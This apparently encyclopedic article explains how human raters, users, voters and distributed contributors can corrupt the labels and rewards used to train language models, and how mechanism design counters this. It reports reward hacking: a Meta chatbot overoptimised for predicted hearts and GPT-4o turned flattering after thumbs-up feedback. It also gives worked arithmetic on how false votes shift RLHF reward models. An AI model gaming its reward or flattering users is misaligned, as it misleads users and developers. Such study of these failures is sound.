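# How suppliers of labels, ratings and rewards game machine learning: misreporting, collusion, sybil accounts and attacks on reward sharing

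## Who supplies training signals and how they can gain by falsifying them

A training signal is any label, comparison, rating, vote or score that developers use to train a machine-learning model or choose between models. Some signals come from a fixed rule, as when a program counts the points in a game. But no such rule exists for much of what people ask of language models. For example, nobody can write a formula that scores tactful letters high and rude ones low. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason developers began asking people which of two outputs is better and training models on the answers.

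Labels, comparisons, ratings and votes depend on who supplies them. A rater (the person or program that supplies them) may want to finish quickly or to make the model favour a certain product or party. Most of the theory on this problem comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people still reveal what they know or want.

### The suppliers

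Paid annotators are the classic suppliers of training signals. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to produce the data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback. The contractors, who had passed a screening test, ranked model answers to about 33,000 prompts. If each prompt went to one contractor and the work was split evenly, each contractor judged about 800 prompts, which is a lot of influence for one person.

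Ordinary users also supply signals, mostly without thinking of it as work. In Meta's chatbot, a user can hold a finger on a reply and pick a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about one message in a thousand receives a heart. Meta's researchers still collected a million examples, trained a model to predict hearts, and then trained a chatbot to write replies that the model predicted would receive them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar use of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

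Visitors to public leaderboards vote on models as a whole. The website LMArena shows visitors answers from two unnamed models side by side. Visitors pick the better answer, and their votes set the ranking. LMArena claims that these votes have changed how laboratories train models and which ones they release, but it has an interest in saying so and offers no measure of the effect.

The rater can also be a language model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes two versions. In Constitutional AI, the developer writes a short list of principles, and a model uses them to criticise and compare outputs. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an off-the-shelf model labels the pairs of outputs directly. The model is not paid, so the relevant interests are those of whoever wrote the principles, trained the rating model or runs it.

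Contributors supply data or model updates and receive a share of a reward. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) built Gauntlet, a payment system on the Bittensor blockchain. Anyone could register, help train a shared model of 1.2 billion parameters on their own hardware, and earn tokens with monetary value. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used the system to train a model of 72 billion parameters. In both runs, a validator (a participant whose scores determine what contributors earn) measures the model's prediction error on a small batch of text before and after applying an update. The validator's score is the training signal here because it determines whose updates enter the model.

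### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers usually use comparisons for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers raters prefer. They start from a model already tuned on examples of good answers, then take three steps.

Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons by having contractors rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so one false ranking can corrupt dozens of comparisons.

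Next comes the reward model, which developers fit to the raters' judgements so that it can score answers no rater has seen. The link between scores and judgements is the Bradley–Terry model, a rule that turns pairwise comparisons into numerical scores by way of win probabilities. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

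or, solved for the scores,

r(A) − r(B) = log( P / (1 − P) ).

Fitting means choosing the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable. Only differences count: adding five to every score changes no probability.

Suppose that 100 raters compare A with B and 60 prefer A. The estimate of P is 0.6, and A leads by log(60/40), about 0.41. Adding twenty false votes for B ties the count at 60 each and reduces the lead to zero. If raters who prefer A vote falsely for B, ten are enough, because each takes a vote from A as well as giving one to B. Leaderboards use the same arithmetic. LMArena describes its ranking as an Elo system, after the chess ratings, and on the usual chess scale a 60–40 record corresponds to a gap of about 70 points.

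The count is a simplification because developers fit one reward model to thousands of prompts together. False votes on one pair therefore also shift the scores of answers that resemble A or B, and honest votes on similar answers counteract the false ones. Finding out how many false votes a real system can withstand requires experiments.

In the last step, optimisation, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the result near the starting model. Rawat gives the ideal solution to this trade-off, in which the trained model produces an answer y with probability proportional to p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ), where p₀ is the starting model's probability and λ is the strength of the penalty. The exponential makes a small lead valuable. If λ is 0.1, for illustration, A's lead of 0.41 multiplies its odds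 against B by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and twenty false votes remove that whole factor.

Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, so false comparisons enter it just as easily.

### Pay and influence

A supplier who falsifies can be after pay or after influence over the model, and the two call for different remedies.

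An annotator who is paid a fixed sum per item earns more per hour if she stops reading the items, and a careless payment formula can reward her well for it. *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, describes a similar problem that Jason Hartline and colleagues met when students graded each other's work. Under one scoring rule, a student could give every piece 80 per cent, without telling good work from bad, and still receive an accuracy score of 96 per cent. Contributors of model updates are similarly tempted to copy when a copied update earns as much as an original one.

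*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models labellers who seek influence. Each labeller has her own view of what the system should do, and her gain depends only on how the finished system behaves, not on her pay. In the paper's example, a labeller misreports her preferences so that a language model will repeat narratives she favours. Leaderboard voters can also seek influence. The site offers them only a say in the ranking, though a company whose model is listed might offer them more.

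A bonus of a few cents for each careful label may keep a bored annotator reading, but it is unlikely to stop someone from lying if a favourable model is worth thousands to them. Conversely, a rule that prevents anyone from steering the outcome by lying gives a rater who does not care about the outcome no reason to read the answers.

Payments can in principle deter suppliers from misreporting to influence a model, if they are large enough and tied to the right quantity. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a generalisation of certain auctions, charges each participant for the loss that their report causes everyone else. Some researchers have adapted it to the training of language models. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical and look for a safer way to combine the reports.

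### Alone, in collusion, or through sybils

One liar among a hundred raters has little effect. Adding one false vote for B changes the count from 60 to 40 to 60 to 41, which reduces A's lead from 0.41 to 0.38. A liar has more influence when there are few raters and each judges many items, as with InstructGPT's 40 contractors, or when the rule for combining reports gives extra weight to extreme opinions.

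She can get the other nineteen votes by recruiting nineteen people or opening nineteen accounts. Recruiting people is collusion, in which distinct participants coordinate to raise their joint gain through false or empty reports. The extra accounts are sybils, identities that a single actor controls and presents as independent. The two can look identical in the table of votes. An identity check that stops the extra accounts does not stop nineteen willing accomplices, but accomplices expect a share of the gain and may reveal the scheme. *Aggregation* notes that even the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which makes honesty the best policy for any single participant, is vulnerable to both.

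The cost of a second identity also matters. Gauntlet let anyone register, but a contributor to the Covenant-72B run was expected to bring at least eight high-end Nvidia processors. A second identity was therefore expensive unless the contributor could reuse the first one's work, so the run included a check for copied updates.

### Other reasons why a signal goes wrong

Raters often disagree honestly, which makes deliberately false judgements harder to detect. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered high for such a complex task. If every judgement is a choice between two answers, a contractor who reverses a random tenth of her judgements lowers her agreement with the others from about 73 to about 68 per cent. If she reverses only judgements on pairs where opinion is evenly split, her agreement rate does not fall.

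A single surprising label does not prove misreporting. In the Bradley–Terry model, an honest rater who values A 0.41 more than B still chooses B about 40% of the time. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore define misreporting as a pattern across labels, in which a strategic rater answers as if she had different preferences from her real ones. Her individual answers are as noisy as an honest rater's.

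Random errors affect the scores differently from deliberate misreporting. Suppose again that the hundred raters would split 60 to 40 if all were honest, but twenty of them, divided in the same proportion, start picking at random. The eighty who still read split 48 to 32, the twenty add about ten votes to each side, and A leads by log(58/42), or 0.32. If the same twenty all vote for B on purpose, the count is 48 to 52 and B leads by 0.08. Random answers shrink a lead, but with enough raters they rarely reverse it. Some of these errors come from tired people doing their best, who would benefit from shorter sessions, and others from annotators who have worked out that reading earns them nothing extra. The second group is careless on purpose, but only to save effort, and does not mind which answer wins.

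Other attackers want only to do damage. Researchers who study this threat usually assume that an adversary controls some fraction of the data, and they look for ways to fit a model that withstands the worst he can do with it. Mechanism designers assume that a supplier has a goal of her own, and they look for a rule that makes telling the truth serve that goal. Twenty false votes for B might come from B's maker or from a vandal, and no one could tell which from the votes alone. A better payment rule might get the maker's hired voters to vote honestly, but the vandal would ignore it, so the defence against him has to limit how much any one source of data can affect the model.

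Reward hacking, in which optimisation finds outputs that score well but that nobody wanted, requires no false reports. In a live test at Meta, the chatbot with the heaviest weight on predicted hearts received 28 per cent more of them. But Han and colleagues found that optimising too strongly for this score produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave hearts to end a conversation warmly, so training had probably picked up a real pattern and exaggerated it.

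OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. It did not suggest that anyone had voted in bad faith.

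The two problems can compound each other, because optimisation exploits errors in the reward model whether they arose by accident or were planted by a liar.

### Equilibrium and incentive compatibility

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which no one can gain by changing only their own. These strategies can be dishonest. For example, in a first-price auction, where the winner pays what she bid, bidders in equilibrium bid less than the item is worth to them.

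A rule is incentive-compatible if each participant does best by reporting what she really believes or wants. One example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If four people bid 2, 6, 4 and 1, the bidder of 6 pays 4. Bidding 5 would not have lowered her price, and bidding 3 would have lost her the item.

Incentive compatibility has a strong and a weak form. Under the strong form, called strategyproofness, honesty is each rater's best strategy whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the RLHF methods they examined are not strategyproof. The weak form requires only that honesty be an equilibrium, meaning that each rater does best by telling the truth as long as the others do too. A rule that meets only the weak form may also have a second equilibrium, in which everyone gives uninformative reports and no one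 gains by being the first to stop.

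## Careless labelling for pay and checks against known answers

An annotator who earns 20 cents per comparison is paid the same whether she reads both answers, always clicks the first or pastes the pair into a chatbot. The company that hired her sees only the label. Economists call this a principal–agent problem with a hidden action. The principal (the company) wants effort from the agent (the annotator) but cannot observe it, so it has to tie her pay to something observable that effort makes more likely.

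Companies often test for careless labelling by mixing check items, also known as golden questions, into the ordinary work. These are items whose right answers the company already knows.

### How large the bonus must be

Suppose that reading an item properly costs the rater c in time and tedium and raises her chance of answering correctly from g to h. The company checks a share q of the items and pays a bonus B for each check she gets right. If she cannot tell which items are checks, reading one more item adds q(h − g)B to her expected bonus. Reading therefore pays when

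q · (h − g) · B ≥ c, that is, when B ≥ c / (q · (h − g)).

Suppose reading an item costs a rater the equivalent of 10 cents in effort and raises her accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent, and 5 per cent of items are checks. The bonus for each correct check then has to be at least 0.10 / (0.05 × 0.40), or $5, to make reading worthwhile. Over 1,000 items, she meets about 50 checks. She gets about 45 of them right if she reads, earning $225 in bonuses, and about 25 right if she guesses, earning $125. The $100 difference equals the cost of reading all 1,000 items.

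The company gets nothing for the $125 it pays the guesser. It could pay $2.50 for a right answer and deduct $2.50 for a wrong one, since only the $5 gap affects whether a rater guesses or takes care. A guesser would then earn nothing on average, and a careful rater would average 10 cents per item, which just covers her effort. But the deductions have to come out of money the company owes the rater, and an honest rater who has a run of bad luck may quit.

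Checking fewer items does not save money on bonuses. With checks on 1 per cent of items, the bonus has to be $25, and the expected bonus for a careful rater stays at 22.5 cents per item. But the rater's pay becomes riskier. A rater who does 100 items now meets one check on average, and even if she reads it carefully, she has a one-in-ten chance of losing the $25 to an honest mistake. Checking more items takes more work, because someone has to establish the right answers and the rater spends time on items that yield no new labels.

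The threat of dismissal can replace the bonus. If one wrong check ends the contract, then by the same formula the job need only be worth $5 more to her than her next best option, which is true of most jobs. But careful raters fail checks too. At five checks per hundred items, a rater with 90 per cent accuracy has a 41 per cent chance of failing at least one. The company therefore has to wait for several failures before dismissing anyone, and it pays the guesser in the meantime. Dismissal also deters her less if she can return immediately through another account.

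### Recognisable checks and reused answers

All of this assumes that raters cannot tell which items are checks. A rater who can recognise the checks will read those and guess the rest. She collects the full bonus, and the company gets 90 per cent accuracy on the checks, whose answers it already had, and 50 per cent on everything else. A larger bonus makes her more careful only with the checks.

Recognising only some of the checks is also costly. If a labeller recognises 80 per cent of them and never mistakes an ordinary item for a check, only one in 96 of the remaining items is a check. The smallest bonus that makes those items worth reading then rises from $5 to $24.

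Good checks are expensive, so a company has reason to reuse them. Each reuse gives raters another chance to remember an item or tell each other about it, and a rater who remembers a check can recognise it and answer it without effort. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions. They warn that too few leave the system open to attack, citing a scheme that Checco, Bates and Demartini described in 2018.

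The company also has to keep the answers secret, which some firms may find hard. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider found 85 documents from the labelling firm Scale AI that anyone with the link could open, some of which could also be edited. The documents contained internal instructions and training data for Scale AI's clients.

Liu and colleagues tested how much it matters whether raters can recognise a check. They hired 90 people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, to choose the safer of two chatbot replies in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were checks. Half the raters saw checks that looked like the other pairs, while the other half saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular reply. Everyone earned £1, plus a 50p bonus if they got both checks right.

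On the remaining seven pairs, raters who passed the disguised checks were right 92.2 per cent of the time, and those who failed were right 81.1 per cent of the time. With the announced checks, the figures were 90.3 and 83.3 per cent. The disguised checks separated good raters from poor ones somewhat better, with a gap of 11 points rather than 7, but I think this is weak evidence because each version had only 45 raters. The researchers assigned the instructed answer at random, so it sometimes pointed to the more harmful reply, and a conscientious rater might have balked at selecting it.

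The experiment shows that checks can sort raters, but it had no group without a bonus, so it cannot show whether the money made anyone read more carefully. The bonus was also small. If careful raters get nine checks in ten right and guessers get half, careful reading raises the chance of passing both checks from 25 to 81 per cent. This adds 28p to the expected bonus, or about 3p for each of the nine pairs.

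### Raters who work just hard enough

Few raters read either everything or nothing. Even those who failed the disguised checks got four pairs in five right. Liu and colleagues therefore measure effort, θ, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one version of their model, θ is the probability that the rater considers an item instead of flipping a coin. In another, θ multiplies the gap between the two answers' scores in the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A's score is 0.41 higher, raters choose A 60 per cent of the time at full effort, 55 per cent at half effort and 50 per cent at zero effort. A lazy rater's labels therefore look like those of someone who sees little difference between the answers.

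The company estimates θ from the rater's answers to n golden questions and pays a bonus if the estimate clears a bar. If her effort were fixed above the bar, the uncertainty of the verdict would fall exponentially in n. But when she is comfortably above the bar, she can read a little less and still almost certainly pass, so she eases off until any further cut would lose her more in expected bonus than it saves her in effort. That leaves her close to the bar, where luck partly decides whether she passes.

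Liu and colleagues prove that, under the best contract that still secures the effort the company wants, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. The company's loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks at least that fast. If the variance follows this rate exactly, going from 25 to 100 golden questions cuts it by a little more than half.

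The theorem assumes that raters are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average. The $5 calculation does not account for risk aversion. A single check with a large enough bonus would be enough for a rater who cares only about average earnings, but a risk-averse rater wants extra pay for taking the gamble. More checks reduce that extra pay.

A rater can also read an item carefully and then report something she does not believe. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, build a principal–agent model in which annotators choose both how hard to work and whether to be truthful. They define three properties that a payment scheme should have:

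- Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility: going by the name, raters should not be able to settle into an equilibrium in which nobody learns anything about the items.
- ω-Bayes–Nash Incentive Compatibility: this is a version, qualified by the parameter ω, of the requirement that honesty be an equilibrium.
- Effort Competitiveness: the name suggests that working should pay at least as well as shirking.

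They propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" can satisfy all three, but it is still a research plan. Schemes that pay raters for agreeing with each other can work without known answers, but checks may still be needed. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) finds that comparing raters can expose naive cheating, but catching raters who do the work and then cheat anyway may take a substantial number of known answers.

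### Chatbots as a substitute for reading

A chatbot gives the rater a better option than guessing. Suppose asking one costs her a cent per item and it gets 85 per cent of the checks right. Reading the item herself then adds only 5 percentage points of accuracy for 9 cents of extra effort, so the smallest bonus that would get her to read rises from $5 to $36. If the chatbot is as accurate as she is, no bonus for accuracy will persuade her to read.

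The best golden questions may be especially easy for a chatbot to answer. Liu and colleagues select the pairs on which a reward model is most certain, because those are likely to have a clear answer. On most of the six datasets they tested, the reward model agreed with human labels on more than 90 per cent of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. Other language models will probably do well on the same pairs, so a rater who forwards everything to a chatbot could pass the checks easily.

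When raters use a chatbot to label, the company doesn't get the human judgement it hired them for, though it might not mind if the labels are accurate. It could have bought the chatbot's labels directly, probably for less. Raters who consult the same chatbot also share its errors, so their agreement is misleading evidence that a label is correct.

Early measurements suggested that crowd workers' use of chatbots was widespread. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written for an earlier study. It flagged between 33 and 46 per cent of the 46 new summaries as ChatGPT's, depending on the threshold used. The sample was tiny, and summarising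 is tedious for people and easy for chatbots, so the result is weak evidence about quicker tasks.

The same group then studied workers on Prolific in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023). About a third of 168 workers appeared to have used a language model for the same kind of summary. In a second experiment with 720 workers, the researchers asked some not to use one and showed them the abstract as an image, which made copying harder. Estimated use fell from 27.6 to 15.9 per cent. The machine-written summaries were much more alike than the human ones but kept more of the essential keywords (40 against 31 per cent), so a quality check based on keywords would have rewarded the workers who used a model.

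Later estimates of chatbot use vary widely by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They inferred chatbot use mainly from what respondents copied and pasted, and found it in under 10 per cent of responses on Prolific and over 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk. All the respondents had approval rates above 98 per cent, so requiring a good record on the platform did little to prevent chatbot use. Pasting is an imperfect sign of chatbot use, and Xu and Malkin had no independent proof of who had used one.

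*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* looks for AI agents, programs that complete a whole survey on their own. Between 6 and 41 per cent of respondents on seven platforms failed its tests, compared with 2.4 per cent of people tested in person.

The most direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The study matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. It found that 68 per cent of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 1 per cent of submissions involved it. Twenty-one workers made 64 per cent of those submissions.

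Under the simple model above, far more workers should have cheated, because they had almost no financial reason not to. Researchers approved 99.6 per cent of the assisted submissions and 99.7 per cent of the others. They even approved all 60 assisted submissions for which the instructions had visibly banned AI. Perhaps most workers are honest or afraid of losing their accounts. Many survey questions also take less time to answer than to put to a chatbot, which fits the finding that assistance was more common in longer tasks. Comparing two long chatbot replies may be more like those longer tasks.

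The true figure could be higher than 1 per cent, because Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT, and about three-quarters of the donors used another AI service more than once a month. Other platforms may also have higher rates, since Prolific has a better reputation than most of its competitors. On the other hand, people who use ChatGPT every week are probably more likely than other workers to use it on a study, so the 1 per cent could be too high for workers in general.

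About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the same format as most preference labels. Prolific's detector screens only open-ended text. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers reported seeing chatbot answers. The most common clue was the writing style, which is absent when a worker just clicks "A is better". Since so few workers did most of the cheating, Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking each worker across many studies as well as checking individual answers.

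### Reports from the labelling firms

These studies mostly concern research participants. The evidence here on firms that sell labels to AI developers comes from press reports based on leaked documents and unnamed workers. None of these reports measures what share of the labels was bad.

The best-known case is Scale AI's work for Google. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a June 2025 investigation by Inc. magazine. Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" programme was supposed to employ people with relevant expertise, but internal documents describe large amounts of spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and GPT-generated text. A former manager told Inc. that nobody verified the degrees that clients required, and that another team had once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's team. Former contractors said that many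 spammers still got paid. Some spammers returned after the firm removed them by using a VPN, which hides a connection's origin, so dismissal was a weak penalty.

A Scale AI spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the firm had "clear safeguards" to remove spam before anything reached customers. Both accounts could be partly true, since spam could have entered the programme without all of it reaching Google.

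More recent reporting describes stricter enforcement. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One of the three had used it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Under internal rules, reviewers who check other contractors' work must judge the overall pattern rather than use AI detectors, which the rules describe as unreliable. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording or suspiciously fast work. Mercor, which had employed two of the contractors, says it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task.

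Firms' own pay rules can also make careless work more attractive. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor describes a client that sharply cut the time allowed per task and withheld pay for any task that ran over. Suppose workers who read carefully have a 10 per cent risk of losing a $2 fee this way, while those who rush have none. That expected loss of 20 cents raises the effective cost of effort from 10 to 30 cents, and the smallest bonus that would make careful work worthwhile rises from $5 to $15.

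Cox also interviewed a fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies and felt guilty about the job. This contractor sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes picked the worst one to sabotage the training.

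## Lying about preferences to steer the model

A rater can read every answer carefully, pass every check and still report falsely because she wants the finished model to behave the way she prefers. Paying her for effort doesn't remove this incentive. The developer has to change how it combines the reports or charge raters for their influence on the model.

### Averages and medians

Suppose three raters each report the level of caution they want from a chatbot, from 0 (answer everything) to 1 (refuse anything doubtful). Their true preferences are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. If all three report honestly, a developer who averages the reports sets the level at 0.5. That is too low for the third rater, so she reports 1 instead, and the average rises to 0.57. She doesn't need to know the others' preferences, only that the average is likely to be lower than the level she wants.

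The other two raters can exaggerate too. If the rater who wants 0.3 reports 0 and the rater who wants 0.4 reports 0.2, the average is 0.4, and none of the three can do better by changing only her own report. In this equilibrium every report is false, so the developer can't tell what anyone wanted.

The median of the honest reports is 0.4, and it stays at 0.4 if the third rater reports 1. She can move it only by reporting less than 0.4, which takes it further from her ideal. Likewise, the rater at 0.3 can only raise it, and the rater at 0.4 already has what she wants. The median is therefore strategyproof here. The classic source is Hervé Moulin's 1980 paper on strategyproofness and single-peaked preferences.

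Preferences are single-peaked if each rater has one ideal level and likes other levels less the further they lie from it on either side. Without this condition, a rater can gain by misreporting. Suppose the third rater likes 0.8 best but thinks a half-cautious chatbot is worse than either a cautious or an incautious one, so she prefers 0.3 to 0.4. She can then report 0 and lower the median from 0.4 to 0.3, which she prefers.

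The result also requires the options to lie on a single line and each person to submit only one report. "Further in the same direction" has no clear meaning when options differ in caution, warmth and length rather than in caution alone, and someone with several accounts can shift the median.

The median need not be worse for the group than the average. If each rater's dissatisfaction equals her distance from the chosen level, total dissatisfaction is 0.5 with the median and 0.6 with the average of honest ratings. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, the average is better, with a total of 0.14 against 0.17. The choice between them therefore depends on how much weight the unhappiest rater should get, as well as on concerns about lying.

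### The voting rule inside standard RLHF

Raters in RLHF compare answers instead of naming levels. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when developers fit one Bradley–Terry model to comparisons from people who disagree, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. In RLHF, an answer's Borda count is its chance of winning a comparison, averaged over all the answers it could face.

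The best fit makes each answer's predicted share of wins equal its recorded share, apart from a small correction that keeps scores from growing too large. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so the answer with more recorded wins gets the higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model free to give any answer any score, conditions that real training meets only roughly.

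The Borda count is easy to manipulate. Suppose two raters rank four answers A, B, C, D, and a third ranks them B, A, C, D. If all three are honest, A wins 8 of its 9 comparisons and B wins 7, so A comes first. If the third rater instead moves A to last place, A's wins fall to 6 while B keeps its 7, so B comes first. Her ranking of B above A is honest, and A still beats B by two to one. She lied only by placing C and D above A, when all three raters prefer A to either.

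Siththaranjan and colleagues take this incentive to lie from voting theory, and they did not observe raters acting on it. They also give a hypothetical case in which honest reports produce a bad result. A college-admissions chatbot asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from poorer families. Most users are well off and mildly prefer other content, so training removes information that the poorer users badly need.

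A comparison records which answer a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average satisfaction from comparisons alone. A poorer student who strongly prefers answers with grant information could make that preference count by ranking every answer without it below even useless ones. That would be misreporting, although many people would sympathise.

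They propose fitting a range of possible scores to each answer instead of a single score, and they tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the features of the answers explained 53 per cent of the variation in scores on the mixed data, compared with 89 and 77 per cent on the two halves separately. The method can therefore show a developer that raters are applying different standards, but it cannot identify the liars, because a rater who pretends to have other tastes looks the same as someone who really has them.

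### One rater against the rest

Kleine Buening and colleagues ask whether any training method can be strategyproof and still serve the raters well. In their setup, each of k raters judges her own fixed set of n pairs. Her satisfaction with an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, such as warmth and brevity, and her weights are private. The developer wants the policy (the finished model's behaviour) that maximises average satisfaction, which the paper calls social welfare.

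A training method π is strategyproof if, for every rater i,

E[ Jᵢ(π(Dᵢ, D₋ᵢ)) ] ≥ E[ Jᵢ(π(D̃ᵢ, D₋ᵢ)) ]

Here Jᵢ is the rater's true satisfaction with the resulting policy, Dᵢ is the set of labels she gives using her true weights, D̃ᵢ is the set she gives using false weights, and D₋ᵢ is everyone else's labels. The inequality has to hold for every choice of false weights, whatever the others report. Each side is an expected value because even an honest rater's answers are partly random.

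Two published methods for learning from raters who disagree fail this test. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, chooses the policy with the highest cautious estimate of total satisfaction. Suppose one rater cares only about warmth and another only about brevity. Answer A scores 1/2 on both, while answer B scores 3/4 on warmth and 0 on brevity. With honest reports, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 3/4. If the first rater pretends to dislike brevity as much as she likes warmth, A's total falls to 1/2 and B wins. Her own satisfaction rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

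The other method, MaxMin-RLHF, favors whoever is worst off. A rater can game it with a similar lie, exaggerating her dislikes so that she appears to be the worst off.

The paper also constructs a case in which one liar does great damage. With illustrative numbers, suppose that ten raters value accuracy at 1 per unit, and answer A supplies almost a full unit of it. An eleventh rater wants something else, and answer B supplies only 0.01 units of that. B also has almost a full unit of a feature nobody cares about, such as semicolons. If the eleventh rater claims to value semicolons at 10 per unit, the highest weight allowed, B wins 9.9995 to 9.9990. She gains 0.01, and the other ten lose about 1 each.

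Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that a single strategic rater can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad. This holds for the proportion of welfare lost, which is 99.9 per cent in this example. But in their construction, each honest rater's preferences weaken as the number of raters grows, so their combined preferences only just match the strongest report one person can make. The same lie would fail against twenty honest raters who each valued accuracy at 1. They also add up the raters' satisfaction in the proof, although the paper defines welfare as the average. If satisfaction is averaged, the absolute loss shrinks as the number of raters grows.

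### What strict strategyproofness costs

A different training method might resist lies like these, but the paper proves that full resistance has a serious drawback. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in 1973 and 1975. The theorem covers voting rules that involve no randomness, can produce at least three different winners, and let voters rank the candidates in any order. Such a rule always makes honesty every voter's best strategy only if it is a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite always wins.

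Kleine Buening and colleagues turn an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes an answer with its own feature, so raters can rank the answers in any order. A rater's favourite is worth 1 to her, her second choice almost 1, and the rest almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would then give a strategyproof voting rule, which must be a dictatorship or have at most two possible winners.

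Obeying a single rater, the dictator, and choosing between two fixed answers can both give poor results. Suppose there are k raters, the dictator's favourite is everyone else's last choice, and her second choice is everyone else's favourite. Obeying her gives an average satisfaction of 1/k, when an average of almost 1 was available. If the rule only chooses between two fixed answers, every rater may find both of them nearly worthless.

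A developer might try to avoid this problem by choosing at random, for example by drawing one rater by lot and following her wishes. For randomised rules, the proof needs a later theorem, which Gibbard published in 1978. Under that theorem, every strategyproof randomised rule is a lottery over rules that each either let one voter decide or choose between two fixed candidates.

Suppose each rater has a different favourite answer, but all share a second choice that they like almost as much. If one rater decides, she picks her own favourite, which nobody else wants. If the choice is between two answers fixed in advance, the shared second choice is unlikely to be one of them, provided enough other answers could have filled that role. The shared second choice therefore almost never wins, and average satisfaction is again about 1/k. This part of the proof uses more answers than raters, which is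 not a problem for text.

For every strategyproof method with k raters, there is a case in which it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. The loss in that case is at least half with two raters and at least 99 per cent with 100. More labels do not reduce this loss, because the proof does not depend on errors in estimating what raters want.

This is a worst case, though. If all 100 raters had the same favourite, drawing one by lot would satisfy everybody.

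Developers can also use a rule that is harder to manipulate but not strategyproof. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests replacing Borda-like averaging with alternatives such as Condorcet-consistent rules, which choose the answer that beats every other by majority whenever such an answer exists. In the example with four answers, the third rater's lie no longer works, because A still beats each other answer by two to one. But Gibbard–Satterthwaite applies to these rules too, so they can still be manipulated in other cases.

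### A median for many features

The theorem applies when raters can hold any ranking. Moulin's median avoids it by allowing only single-peaked preferences on a line. Kleine Buening and colleagues look for a similar restriction that suits models with many features, and they propose a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights under which a rater's recorded choices are most probable. The method has five steps:

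1. Estimate each rater's weights from her comparisons alone.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the set of weights that are reasonably compatible with her answers. This set shrinks as she judges more pairs.
3. Pick one set of weights for each rater from her compatible set and take the median feature by feature. Repeat this for every possible combination of picks, to get all the medians the data allow.
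4. Score each policy by the lowest welfare it would have under any of those medians.
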